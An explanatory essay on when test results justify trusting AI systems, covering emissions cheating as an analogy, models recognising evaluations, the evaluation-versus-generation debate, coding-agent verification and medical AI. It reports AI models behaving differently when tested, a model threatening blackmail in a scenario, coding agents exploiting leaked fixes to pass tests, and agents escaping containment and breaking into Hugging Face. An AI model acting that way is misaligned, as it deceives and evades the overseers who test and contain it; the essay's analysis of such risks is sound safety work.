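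In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until it ended. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have produced the same low readings. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

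Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without its developers intending it, because tests often look artificial. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked models to judge which were which. Given one of each at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human baseline.

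A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and noticing one may not change its behaviour. There is some evidence that models do notice tests unprompted and behave differently as a result. In the blackmail scenario from the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail after researchers suppressed its internal signs that the scenario was fake. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". That does not establish that recognising tests changed Sol's results, and METR was mainly measuring its capabilities, not how it behaved when unobserved.

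METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to notice, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but it means that a good result can no longer establish that a model is well behaved, since a model that hides its misbehaviour would produce the same result. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR therefore asks for evidence from inside the companies, including whether training may be suppressing signs of misbehaviour that the model would otherwise show.

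The 3/p rule doesn't work for a model that behaves differently whenever it detects a test. The tests it detects are not a sample of its behavior in real use, so 3,000 of them establish no more about that behavior than three would. Testers can make their tests more realistic, or record what the model does in real use, as the researchers did with the cars.

### What can a score show without the mechanism?

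Some conclusions about a system require no knowledge of how it works. A single failure proves that the system can fail in that way. A long run of successes on randomly chosen cases puts a limit on the failure rate for cases from the same source, as long as the system behaves the same way when it is not being tested. A buyer can also compare two systems on her own tasks, in the set-up she will actually use, and pick the better one. She must make sure that neither system has had access to the answers, which is easier with her private tasks than it was with SWE-bench Verified.

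A tester needs to know more to conclude that a system has a certain ability. If a model correctly fixes a software fault, the tester has to rule out that it remembered the fix or found the hidden tests. This requires some knowledge of how the model got its answer, though far less than a full account of the weights. Reading the record of what the model did, or asking it to complete a problem from a fragment, was enough to expose many of the cases above. A low score can also mislead. It would have been wrong to conclude from Sol's 13.3 percent that the model could not learn the games, because the low score came from the harness. Recognizing this required knowing how the harness handled the model's reasoning.

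Very rare failures and performance under new conditions are harder to predict from test results. A technician who has tested a beam at 4 metres needs either theory or more tests to predict how it will perform at 8 metres. More testing isn't feasible for failures as rare as one in 10⁹ hours, so confidence has to come from a proof or knowledge of the design. People have neither for large neural networks, so test results alone can't justify claiming that one is that reliable.

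Suppose the hospital has tested its program on 299 children's scans without a mistake, and then buys a new scanner. The hospital can test the program on another 299 scans from the new machine. Or, if someone has found out which features of a scan the program relies on, the hospital can check that the new scanner reproduces those features, and perhaps test far fewer scans. At present, hardly anyone can tell the hospital what those features are, so it will have to collect the 299 scans.

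## Is judging a system easier than building one?

Testing a program on 299 scans is a lot of work for a hospital, but far less work than writing a program that reads them. People can often judge things they couldn't make, such as a meal or a piece of music. Some AI researchers have generalized from this to the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, where "generation" means producing something, with or without generative understanding. They hope to rely on this principle when AI systems do work that people could not do themselves. Others think it fails in the cases where it matters most.

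### Finding factors and checking them

Much of the principle's appeal comes from computing. For example, someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn, and would succeed on the twenty-fourth try, with 89. Someone given the answer, 89 and 97, can check it with one multiplication.

The gap grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

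P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, even for enormous grids, because a completed grid is such evidence. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. Nobody has proved it, but 88 percent of the 124 respondents to a 2018 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch believed it.

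Even if P ≠ NP, factoring could be one of the problems in NP that can be solved quickly. The conjecture also concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), pointed out in 2022 that it therefore wouldn't show that checking is easier than solving in general, only that it is easier among problems where checking is easy.

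The same primes can illustrate the opposite case. Suppose Alice multiplies two 300-digit primes and gives Bob only the product, telling him that it has exactly two prime factors. She produced the number easily, but Bob has no practical way to check her claim. If she also gives him the factors, he can check it at once.

### Programs that halt

Wentworth's own example was a program that halts, or eventually stops. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. For instance, a few lines of code can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one. Mathematicians have been unable to determine since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether this program halts.

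Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. The newsletter *Computer Things* explains that this rules out a perfect bug finder for all programs, though people may still settle specific cases. Grinnell College's *Program Verification* (2007) notes that mathematicians have proved some programs correct, but that nobody can fully automate the process.

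Wentworth's comparison is somewhat unfair because the writer has to produce only one program, of any kind, while the checker has to be able to check any program that someone might write. A program that prints "hello", for example, is as easy to check as to write. Still, people who judge other people's work do face this disadvantage. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), observed that people can stay within what they understand when they make something, but have to check whatever they are given.

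The maker can reduce this disadvantage by explaining the work. Suppose a program repeats a step, and a note states that a counter starts at a positive whole number, drops by one each time, and stops the program when it reaches zero. A reader who confirms that the note is true knows that the program halts. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalized the common belief that finding such true statements about a program is harder than checking ones already supplied.

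### "Try again"

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that people who ask for work don't have to accept everything they get. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that is higher by only a millionth of an inch, he can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

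Rejecting any solution that is hard to check is a good answer to the halting example, since plenty of programs obviously halt. It works less well if every good solution is hard to check, because the person asking would then reject them all. It also assumes that people can tell when they have failed to check something. Wentworth worried that a maker trying to get work accepted may come up with work that looks clear but is wrong.

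Christiano agreed that someone hiding a flaw needs only one place to put it, while the defender has to search everywhere. But he thought the defender could use AI systems to search, because it is usually easy to confirm a security hole once somebody points it out. He had looked at some results of a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

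Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so not having seen such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare. He thought the unreliability of juries suggested that ordinary people often can't recognise a correct argument when a lawyer presents it. Another commenter objected that juries might also go wrong because courts instruct them badly or they ignore the instructions. Christiano answered that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. If they couldn't agree whether a piece of software had a hole, someone could settle it by attacking the software.

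Christiano is probably right about confirming faults, at least in software. But as one commenter noted, people could keep confirming and fixing faults one at a time without establishing that none are left.

### One bad input

Suppose a client orders a program that reports whether any whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 is odd or even. A dishonest contractor writes a correct program, then adds a line that makes it answer "even" for the odd number 7,403,118,562,990,417,355.

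If the client can only feed in numbers and look at the answers, she has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ numbers to try. Testing a billion a second, she would need about 585 years. If the contractor chose the bad number at random, a full year of testing has about one chance in 585 of finding it.

How hard the fault is to find depends on what the client may inspect. If she can read the code, she will find the fault in seconds, because the program is only a few lines long. In a program of a million lines, she could run a few thousand tests with a coverage tool, which records which lines have run. The contractor's extra line would be among those that had never run, and she could look at it. A verification program could also treat the line as an equation and solve it for the bad number.

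The contractor could hide the number better with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The program could apply the function to each input and give the wrong answer only if the result matched a stored value. The client would see that some number might trigger the wrong answer, but not which one, or whether any did. Christiano's reply works well here. The client can send the program back because telling odd numbers from even ones doesn't require a one-way function.

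She could inspect every weight of a trained network and still not know what to object to. No single line causes the fault, and nobody can say what the weights of an honest network should look like. She could ask for a network that people can read, such as one of OpenAI's networks with few connections, but these are still small and very expensive to train. Inspection helps only as far as she understands what she is looking at, which is one way that generative understanding makes evaluation easier.

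Someone who is told which number makes a program fail can confirm the fault by running the program once with that number. Given the right evidence, it is therefore easy to check that a program has a fault, but it is hard to check by testing that it has none.

### Leike's principle and Wei's law

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research, and hoped that AI systems could do much of that research while people judged the results.

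In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave examples from outside computing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and buyers can choose the smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. He allowed for exceptions in cryptography, where it is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption.

The sport example supports him because the rules define what counts as winning. The smartphone example supports him only partly, because a buyer knows whether she likes the screen but can't tell in the shop whether the battery will fail in its third year. Alignment research may be similarly mixed. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of it are easier to evaluate than others.

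Leike expected people to need help with some judgments. Few people can find every fault in a large program, but a second AI system could point out possible faults for them to confirm. Systems that people had learned to trust on easier tasks could then help them judge harder tasks. He acknowledged that it would be difficult to know when to trust such an assistant, because people couldn't evaluate its work directly.

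He also proposed a way to measure whether an assistant helps. Researchers take a real answer, put a subtle flaw into a copy, and show each reviewer only one of the two. Some reviewers have the assistant and some don't, and the researchers compare how many in each group find the flaw. The method can mislead if the planted flaws are easier to spot than natural ones. In an earlier study of text summaries, people found more flaws when they had criticisms written by a language model, though Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle.

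A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's plan, raised a more serious objection. If developers select the research that looks most promising to human reviewers, they will also select research that fools those reviewers. Planting flaws at random doesn't test for this, because those flaws weren't selected for their ability to fool reviewers.

Jason Wei, another AI researcher, made a different claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). He accepted that checking is sometimes as hard as solving, as when someone adds two 900-digit numbers, and sometimes harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. What he called verifier's law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five conditions:

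- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check closely follows real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, so that a better attempt scores higher than a worse one.

Factoring large numbers meets the first four conditions but not the last, since a guess that is two away from a factor is no more useful than one that is a trillion away. Thompson's early scoring of circuits had the same drawback.

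Wei's evidence is that AI systems have done well on most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to score. But he says that benchmarks without a quick and reliable check are less likely to become popular, so the record contains few tasks on which the law could have failed. There is still good reason to expect the law to hold roughly, because training needs an enormous number of attempts, and a computer can judge all of them if scoring each one takes little computation.

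The law is compatible with Wentworth's view, since it doesn't imply that most important tasks are easy to check. If both are right, AI systems will improve fastest at work that people can score easily, and people will have more trouble getting the rest done well.

### What buyers don't notice

In his 2024 essay, Wentworth moved from computing to household objects. He expected that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws he would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, companies have little reason to remove them. He expected the same problem in alignment research that people delegate to AI.

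He and Christiano had argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow some of the room's air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. The buyer feels cold air from the machine and may never learn how much more a better design would have cooled the room.

Commenters objected that anyone who looked long enough would find faults in nearly anything, and that buyers have limited time. One said that when he learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered good ideas he hadn't noticed. He also pointed out that people gain a great deal by relying on others' work, even though they check little of it.

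The household goods show that a buyer's quick judgement can miss things that matter. They don't show that judging is harder than building, since Wentworth couldn't have built a better refrigerator in the time it took him to choose one. But his argument depends only on the first claim. Leike's plan works only if people, with whatever help they have, can evaluate well enough to catch the important flaws, and they might fail to do that even if evaluation is easier than generation.

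Much of this disagreement comes from treating a product as if it had only one quality to check. Anyone with a thermometer can check that a refrigerator stays at four degrees. But to judge whether it is the best one for her, a buyer also has to know which properties will matter to her over ten years, and Wentworth doubts that people know this even about themselves. Wei also treats a product this way when he says that anyone can quickly verify that a photo-sharing website works, although building one takes a team years. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

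Wei also mentions the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A computer can easily check that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so it can choose the better of two arrangements. But these checks don't prove that no smaller outer hexagon is possible.

But judging the whole can be easier than judging a part. Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. When it fails, everyone can see the failure, but the worker who made one small connector may never find out whether his part was good.

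### Checking the work of coding agents

Alibaba's Qwen team claimed in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that checking a solution used to be easier than producing one, but that coding agents are reversing this. These agents are language models that read files, run commands and edit programs over many steps. The team argued that they now produce complicated programs easily, while people struggle to verify that the programs do what they wanted. Any check captures only part of what a user wants, and a model trained to pass it also learns ways to pass without doing what the user wants. The team tried four kinds of check.

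The first was a set of tests for repairs to public software. Some attempts passed because the model had found the published repair, so the team added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt and penalised such shortcuts. As the model discovered new shortcuts, the team added them to the monitor's list. On average across three benchmarks, the share of problems the model solved while using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, and the share it solved without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent.

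Added together, these figures show that the share passing the tests fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent. Someone who saw only the test results would have preferred the model that cheated. The monitor improved the evaluation by using information about how the model produced each repair. But the "clean" solutions are only those the monitor did not flag, so they may include shortcuts it missed.

For web pages, the team first used an AI judge that looked at the code and screenshots. Models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that clicked through each page in a live browser and scored what happened. Models trained with this judge did better on test problems, and their code stayed about the same length.

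For everyday programming, the team used the reactions of professional engineers, who, like Plato's flute player, know what they want from the tool. After their opening requests, 76.6 percent of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20 percent were negative and 3.5 percent were positive. Compared with ordinary training that ignored these reactions, a method that used them raised the score on one of the company's own benchmarks from 14.8 to 28.1 percent. Users can therefore provide valuable information, even though they seldom say when something has gone well.

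The hardest case was judging an entire program that a model had written from a description. The team had an AI evaluator choose the best of up to four versions, and counted the choice as right if that version also did best on the original project's tests. With its early instructions, the evaluator was right 57.9 percent of the time. It often read the code without running it properly, and sometimes it repaired faults before judging the program or gave reasons to disregard them. Better instructions raised the figure to 67.4 percent, but even more detailed ones lowered it to 59.6 percent. The strongest model tried as an evaluator reached 70.4 percent. Random choice would have been right roughly a quarter of the time, so the evaluator was useful but still often wrong.

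The team also used an evaluator to select training examples. A model trained on 9,139 selected examples scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number chosen at random. But a model trained for longer on all 19,050 examples, without the evaluator, scored 24.8.

These results are good evidence that checks need to improve as models do, and that a check of one property can fail badly once developers train a model to pass it. They don't show that checking has become harder than building, because the team didn't compare the effort each takes. The team also cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem was already true in 1953, so it can't explain a reversal caused by better models.

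*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares costs in a small preliminary study of one coding agent. Checking every step raised the total cost to 2.32 times the original, so the checking cost more than the work itself, and the agent solved 76.0 percent of its problems. Checking only the steps where the agent was finishing its work, about 4 percent of all steps, raised the cost to 1.29 times the original, and the agent solved 76.6 percent. Checking at regular intervals helped less, so the saving depended on knowing which steps to check.

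## When is it reasonable to rely on a system judged only by its results?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for even longer and still aren't sure why it works. They relied on both drugs because patients who took them got better.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that people should judge medical AI by its results. Ratti and Zuchowski call his article influential in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* Other writers disagree about whether to rely on systems that nobody can explain, partly because they have different systems in mind.

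### Medicines that nobody could explain

London argues that doctors manage without explanations, and also that explanations have misled them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after less drastic surgery. Researchers also had reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. In a large American trial, people who took it with a form of vitamin A were more likely to get lung cancer and to die than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had a reason to expect each one to work.

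London concludes that where theory is this weak, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate program because people can understand how it works will miss illnesses that the more accurate one would have found. He would limit each program to the tasks it has been tested on, as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses.

He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and that, if so, designers have reason to build the interpretable one. An accurate program helps nobody if doctors ignore it. But this argument depends on how doctors behave, and they already prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works.

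A well-known pneumonia case is harder for London to answer. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was among the most accurate. Another program produced readable rules from the same records, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use it because a hospital that trusted it might send asthmatic patients home.

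London rightly points out that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that using it to decide who needs care would be a mistake because nobody had tested it for that task. But testing the network on more hospital records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had gone to intensive care too. The researchers noticed the problem only because they could read the rules. A trial in which doctors acted on the network's advice might also have revealed it, but only by harming some of the patients. London does want such trials before hospitals use a program routinely, but this case is a good reason to look for readable signs of trouble before running one.

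### Trusting a process with a good record

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that a researcher may believe a computer simulation's result, even though the simulation goes through far too many steps for a person to check, if it is a reliable process, meaning one that gives mostly correct results. They take this idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too.

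The researcher still needs grounds for thinking the simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek suggest four:

- Verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether several differently built models give the same result.
- The record of past successes and failures.
- The judgement of experts, which they consider rather weak on its own.

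Each of these needs support too. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is untrustworthy if its random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

Their position therefore relies on more than results. Verifying a simulation requires knowing which equations it is supposed to solve. When two models of an epidemic in Italy agree, this gives some reason to trust them because researchers know how the models differ. One simulates individual people, and the other simulates populations linked by travel. A neural network that recognises faces has no such equations to check, and two networks trained on the same photographs may make the same mistake for the same reason.

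Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the account to machine learning, and he does not think that a high score makes a network reliable. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, some 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups. (Durán says that it classified about 95 percent of the faces correctly. What the score means is that, given one photograph from each group, the network would rate the convicted person's face as more criminal about 95 percent of the time.)

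As a check, Wu and Zhang gave the photographs random labels and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the network had detected a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the facial measurements Wu and Zhang reported, such as the curve of the upper lip, are what one would expect if the people without convictions were smiling slightly.

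Durán wants evidence from outside the network, including how researchers in the field work and what experts know. In this case, knowing how people pose for photographs was more useful than any further test on the same pictures. That knowledge is about the data rather than the mechanism, so the example supports his view that people can judge a network's reliability without examining its inner workings. But it also means judging a network "only by its results" usually involves knowing a lot about where the results came from.

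### Limits imposed from outside

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) assumes that neural networks will stay opaque but argues that people can still know a good deal about what a network can't do. A network can use only information that it received, in training or afterwards, or could work out from what it received. Nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from the laws of physics, for example. A network trained only to recognise images will not be able to prove theorems, because training with tightly limited resources leaves no room for abilities that need many resources and do not help with the task.

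Drexler would also build large systems out of separate parts and monitor what passes between them. For example, a program that organises food production would normally send other programs requests about recipes and deliveries. If it requests instructions for making a nerve poison that could go into food, its operators should get a warning, and they can see why without reading any of the program's weights.

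These limits are real, and engineers can set them without understanding the mechanism, but they work best for a specialised network. A developer who trains a chatbot on a large part of the public web has withheld very little information from it, and predicting text turns out to require many other abilities. Drexler revisited the report in 2023, four years after publishing it. He thought the uses of language models still fitted his argument about opacity, since developers adapt one general model to many limited jobs. But he worried that a model that can imitate many kinds of people could also act out a dangerous one, and he now thought general-purpose agents might be easier to build than he had expected.

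### The night that lasted for months

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (Gillies, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Leibniz to show what a long record of success can leave out. The Greeks, the Romans and every other people known to them had seen day turn to night and back within every twenty-four hours. Two thousand years is about 730,000 days without an exception, so by the 3/p rule the failure rate should be below about four in a million. But Dutch sailors who spent the winter of 1596 on Nova Zembla, an Arctic island, did not see the sun for nearly three months.

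More observations from Rome would not have helped, but astronomy does. The earth's axis tilts by about 23.4 degrees, so at noon in midwinter the sun's height above the northern horizon's opposite side, in degrees, is

height = 90 − latitude − 23.4

For Rome, at a latitude of 42 degrees, this gives 24.6 degrees. For the sailors, at 76 degrees, it gives −9.4 degrees, so the sun never rises. The rule starts to fail at a latitude of about 66.6 degrees, which anyone could have calculated from the formula without leaving Rome.

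Gillies says the astronomer has "knowledge with a rationale", which comes with a theory that can be used to work out where a rule stops working. Observations of tides and pendulums also support the corrected rule about sunsets, because they support Newton's theory. Gillies contrasts this kind of knowledge with "knowledge how", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A witty person shows that they know how to make jokes by being funny, even though they can't give a recipe for them. Gillies thinks neural networks have knowledge how, and that this is enough for jobs such as translation, which people also do without being able to say how.

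He does not think good results are enough for a court or an employer. A judge has to give reasons that an appeal court can examine. A rejected job applicant who sues for discrimination can demand reasons too, and a network trained on past hiring decisions may have learned the prejudices behind them.

One reply is that people's reasons are often unreliable. A manager may give sensible grounds for a decision she made on a first impression. Tests of results can also expose prejudice without an explanation of how the decisions were made. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented applications to American employers and found that applicants with typically white names got about 50 percent more calls than applicants with typically Black names. Researchers can test a network the same way, and more cheaply. But they will find only the prejudices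 they think to test for, and an applicant still won't know why she was turned down.

Gillies also reports the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that people may learn something about a finished network from its training data. Deep Patient, a network trained on medical records, predicted severe diabetes and schizophrenia better than competing models but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that someone had been tested was little use for prediction. Gillies accepts this as a partial rationale but doubts it would work for a language model, because the training data are too large and varied.

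He has not always been right about which systems can work without a rationale. He thought self-driving cars were unlikely to become a reality because they make strange mistakes, but when he wrote this, driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. The companies running them had built a record by driving millions of miles on particular streets, and they limited their cars to places they had prepared for.

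### Does accuracy require a black box?

London assumes that a hospital may have to choose between an accurate program and a readable one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this choice is not usually necessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a simple model can usually be as accurate as a complicated one when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or blood pressure.

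Her best-known example is a set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use. A defendant can check whether a clerk entered his age correctly and whether a mistake changed the prediction, but he may never find this out if the program is secret and uses many more facts.

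Rudin also objects to keeping the black box and adding a second program to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have depended on age in a more complicated way than their formula allowed, which could make an effect of age look like an effect of race.

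Rudin's argument answers London well where a readable model exists. Nobody has to sacrifice any patients to get one, so the burden is on the seller of the black box to show that it is more accurate. Readable models are harder to build for images, though Rudin's group has built image classifiers that point to the parts of known pictures that a new picture resembles. Nobody has a readable program that can do what a chatbot does. In such cases, people do face the choice London describes.

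Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers of chatbots and their successors can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, because such a model might behave well whenever they could see it. He said they also can't put a firm limit on a model's mistakes, which keeps models out of work where a single mistake could be disastrous. He hoped interpretability would become something like a medical scan that finds most of a model's problems, and set 2027 as Anthropic's target.

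In one experiment, a group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and four other groups tried to find it. The three groups that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the group that failed could only talk to the model. This is some evidence that access to more than results helps, but searching the training data also helped, so the success was not due to interpretability alone.

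Amodei did not argue that people should stop using models until they can explain them, and his company still releases models that nobody can fully explain. The methods can't yet give the assurance he wants, because a model may be deceptive even if the Jacobian lens shows no sign of it.

### Are drug trials a fair comparison?

The most obvious difficulty with London's comparison is probably that programs can change faster than drugs. A lithium tablet contains the same compound that doctors tested decades ago, but a developer may replace a program every few weeks. The results of a three-year trial would then apply to a program nobody uses any more.

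Regulators have a partial answer. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of medical software submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test each one, and then make those changes without applying again. This works if the maker can say in advance what will change. Such a plan would be hard to write for a chatbot whose next version may have abilities its developers don't yet know about.

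A program may also face new circumstances without changing itself. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a network that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. The virus mutated and those symptoms became less common, so the network would have become less accurate. People could have predicted this if they had known which symptoms it relied on. Medicine has a similar problem when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic that passed its trials, but doctors know what resistance is and can test for it in a patient's sample.

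Ratti and Zuchowski therefore treat drug trials as a source of ideas, without assuming that the same kind of trial will work for software. They draw on London's earlier argument, made with Jonathan Kimmelman, that a drug isn't useful without information about how to use it. Researchers have to find out the right dose, how often to give it, which patients benefit, and where the benefit ends. For a network, the equivalent information includes what it is for, who should use it and on what equipment, what data it learned from, and how its developers measured its performance. A hospital can compare these conditions with its own before it buys the program.

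Trials can work well for judging a system on a limited task. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI program. In results published in 2023, AI-supported screening found at least as many cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. The researchers didn't need to know how the program recognised tumours to establish this. But radiologists were still involved, so the result doesn't show what would happen without them.

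A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, makes a similar distinction. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all unexplainable medical AI.

No change to the trial's design fully removes one difference between testing a drug and testing a language model. Researchers hide from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug, because people who know may behave differently. The drug itself can't recognise a trial. If a language model can recognise a test and act differently in it, researchers have to worry about how the model reacts to being tested, as well as how people do.

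### What has to be true before results are enough

London's mammogram readers and Amodei's future agents differ in ways that explain much of the disagreement. Results are good grounds for reliance when most of these conditions hold:

- The circumstances are stable, so that cases in use resemble cases in the test.
- People can define success, and can tell whether a particular answer was right.
- Mistakes come to light quickly, before many more have happened.
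- The harm from any mistake is limited, and preferably reversible.
- The system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

An early neural network for reading postcodes met nearly all of these conditions. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained it on 7,291 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. It misread 5 percent of 2,007 other digits. When they set aside the roughly 12 percent that it classified with the least confidence, it misread 1 percent of the rest.

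A US postcode has five digits. If difficult digits were spread at random, the network would accept all five on 0.88⁵, or 53 percent, of envelopes, and about 5 percent of those would contain a mistake. It would probably accept more than 53 percent, because a person with bad handwriting usually writes several bad digits. A clerk could read the envelopes it rejects. The post office can also compare the postcode with the name of the town, which would catch many of the mistakes.

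A post office can justify using a network that reads postal codes without explaining the network's weights. The ten digits don't change from year to year, everyone agrees on what a clearly written 7 is, and a carrier who gets a letter for another town sends it back. Most mistakes only delay a letter. The network has no way to detect that an envelope is a test, and nothing in its training would reward it for treating one differently. These conditions can still fail, though. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke that an American may read as a 7, so a post office in France should test the network again before using it.

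A general-purpose agent, such as a language model that can run programs and send messages, meets few of these conditions. Its users give it tasks that nobody thought to test, and its developers keep changing it. They may disagree about whether it has done a task well, such as rewriting a company's strategy. A security hole in a program it has written may stay hidden for years. An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it, as happened when agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Language models can also often tell when they are being tested.

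But people rely on a system for a particular job, and they can choose one that meets more of the conditions. Suppose a company uses an agent to match invoices with orders in a copy of its accounts, and a clerk approves every payment. Success is fairly clear, the clerk sees mistakes the same day, and the company can discard the copy. A good record on several thousand invoices would be reasonable grounds for trusting the agent with the next one, but weak grounds for giving it the bank password.

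These arrangements need checking too. The clerk limits the harm only if she reads the invoices she approves, and she may stop reading them after a thousand correct ones. The copy limits the harm only if the agent can't get out of it, and the agents in July got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. So the company's confidence ought to rest partly on knowing how it built the restrictions, because engineers can understand those much better than they understand the agent.

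### What an aviation regulator asks for

Developers of ordinary aircraft software have to link each requirement to the code that meets it, and each piece of code to a requirement. An inspector can then find out why any line is there. Nobody can link the weights of a neural network to requirements in this way, because no single weight exists to meet a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an approach it calls learning assurance in its 2024 guidance for machine learning. EASA asks for evidence of how a developer produced the network as well as how the network performs. The developer has to define the conditions in which the network will operate, including weather, lighting and camera position. The developer then has to show that the training data cover those conditions and are correctly labelled, and keep the test data separate.

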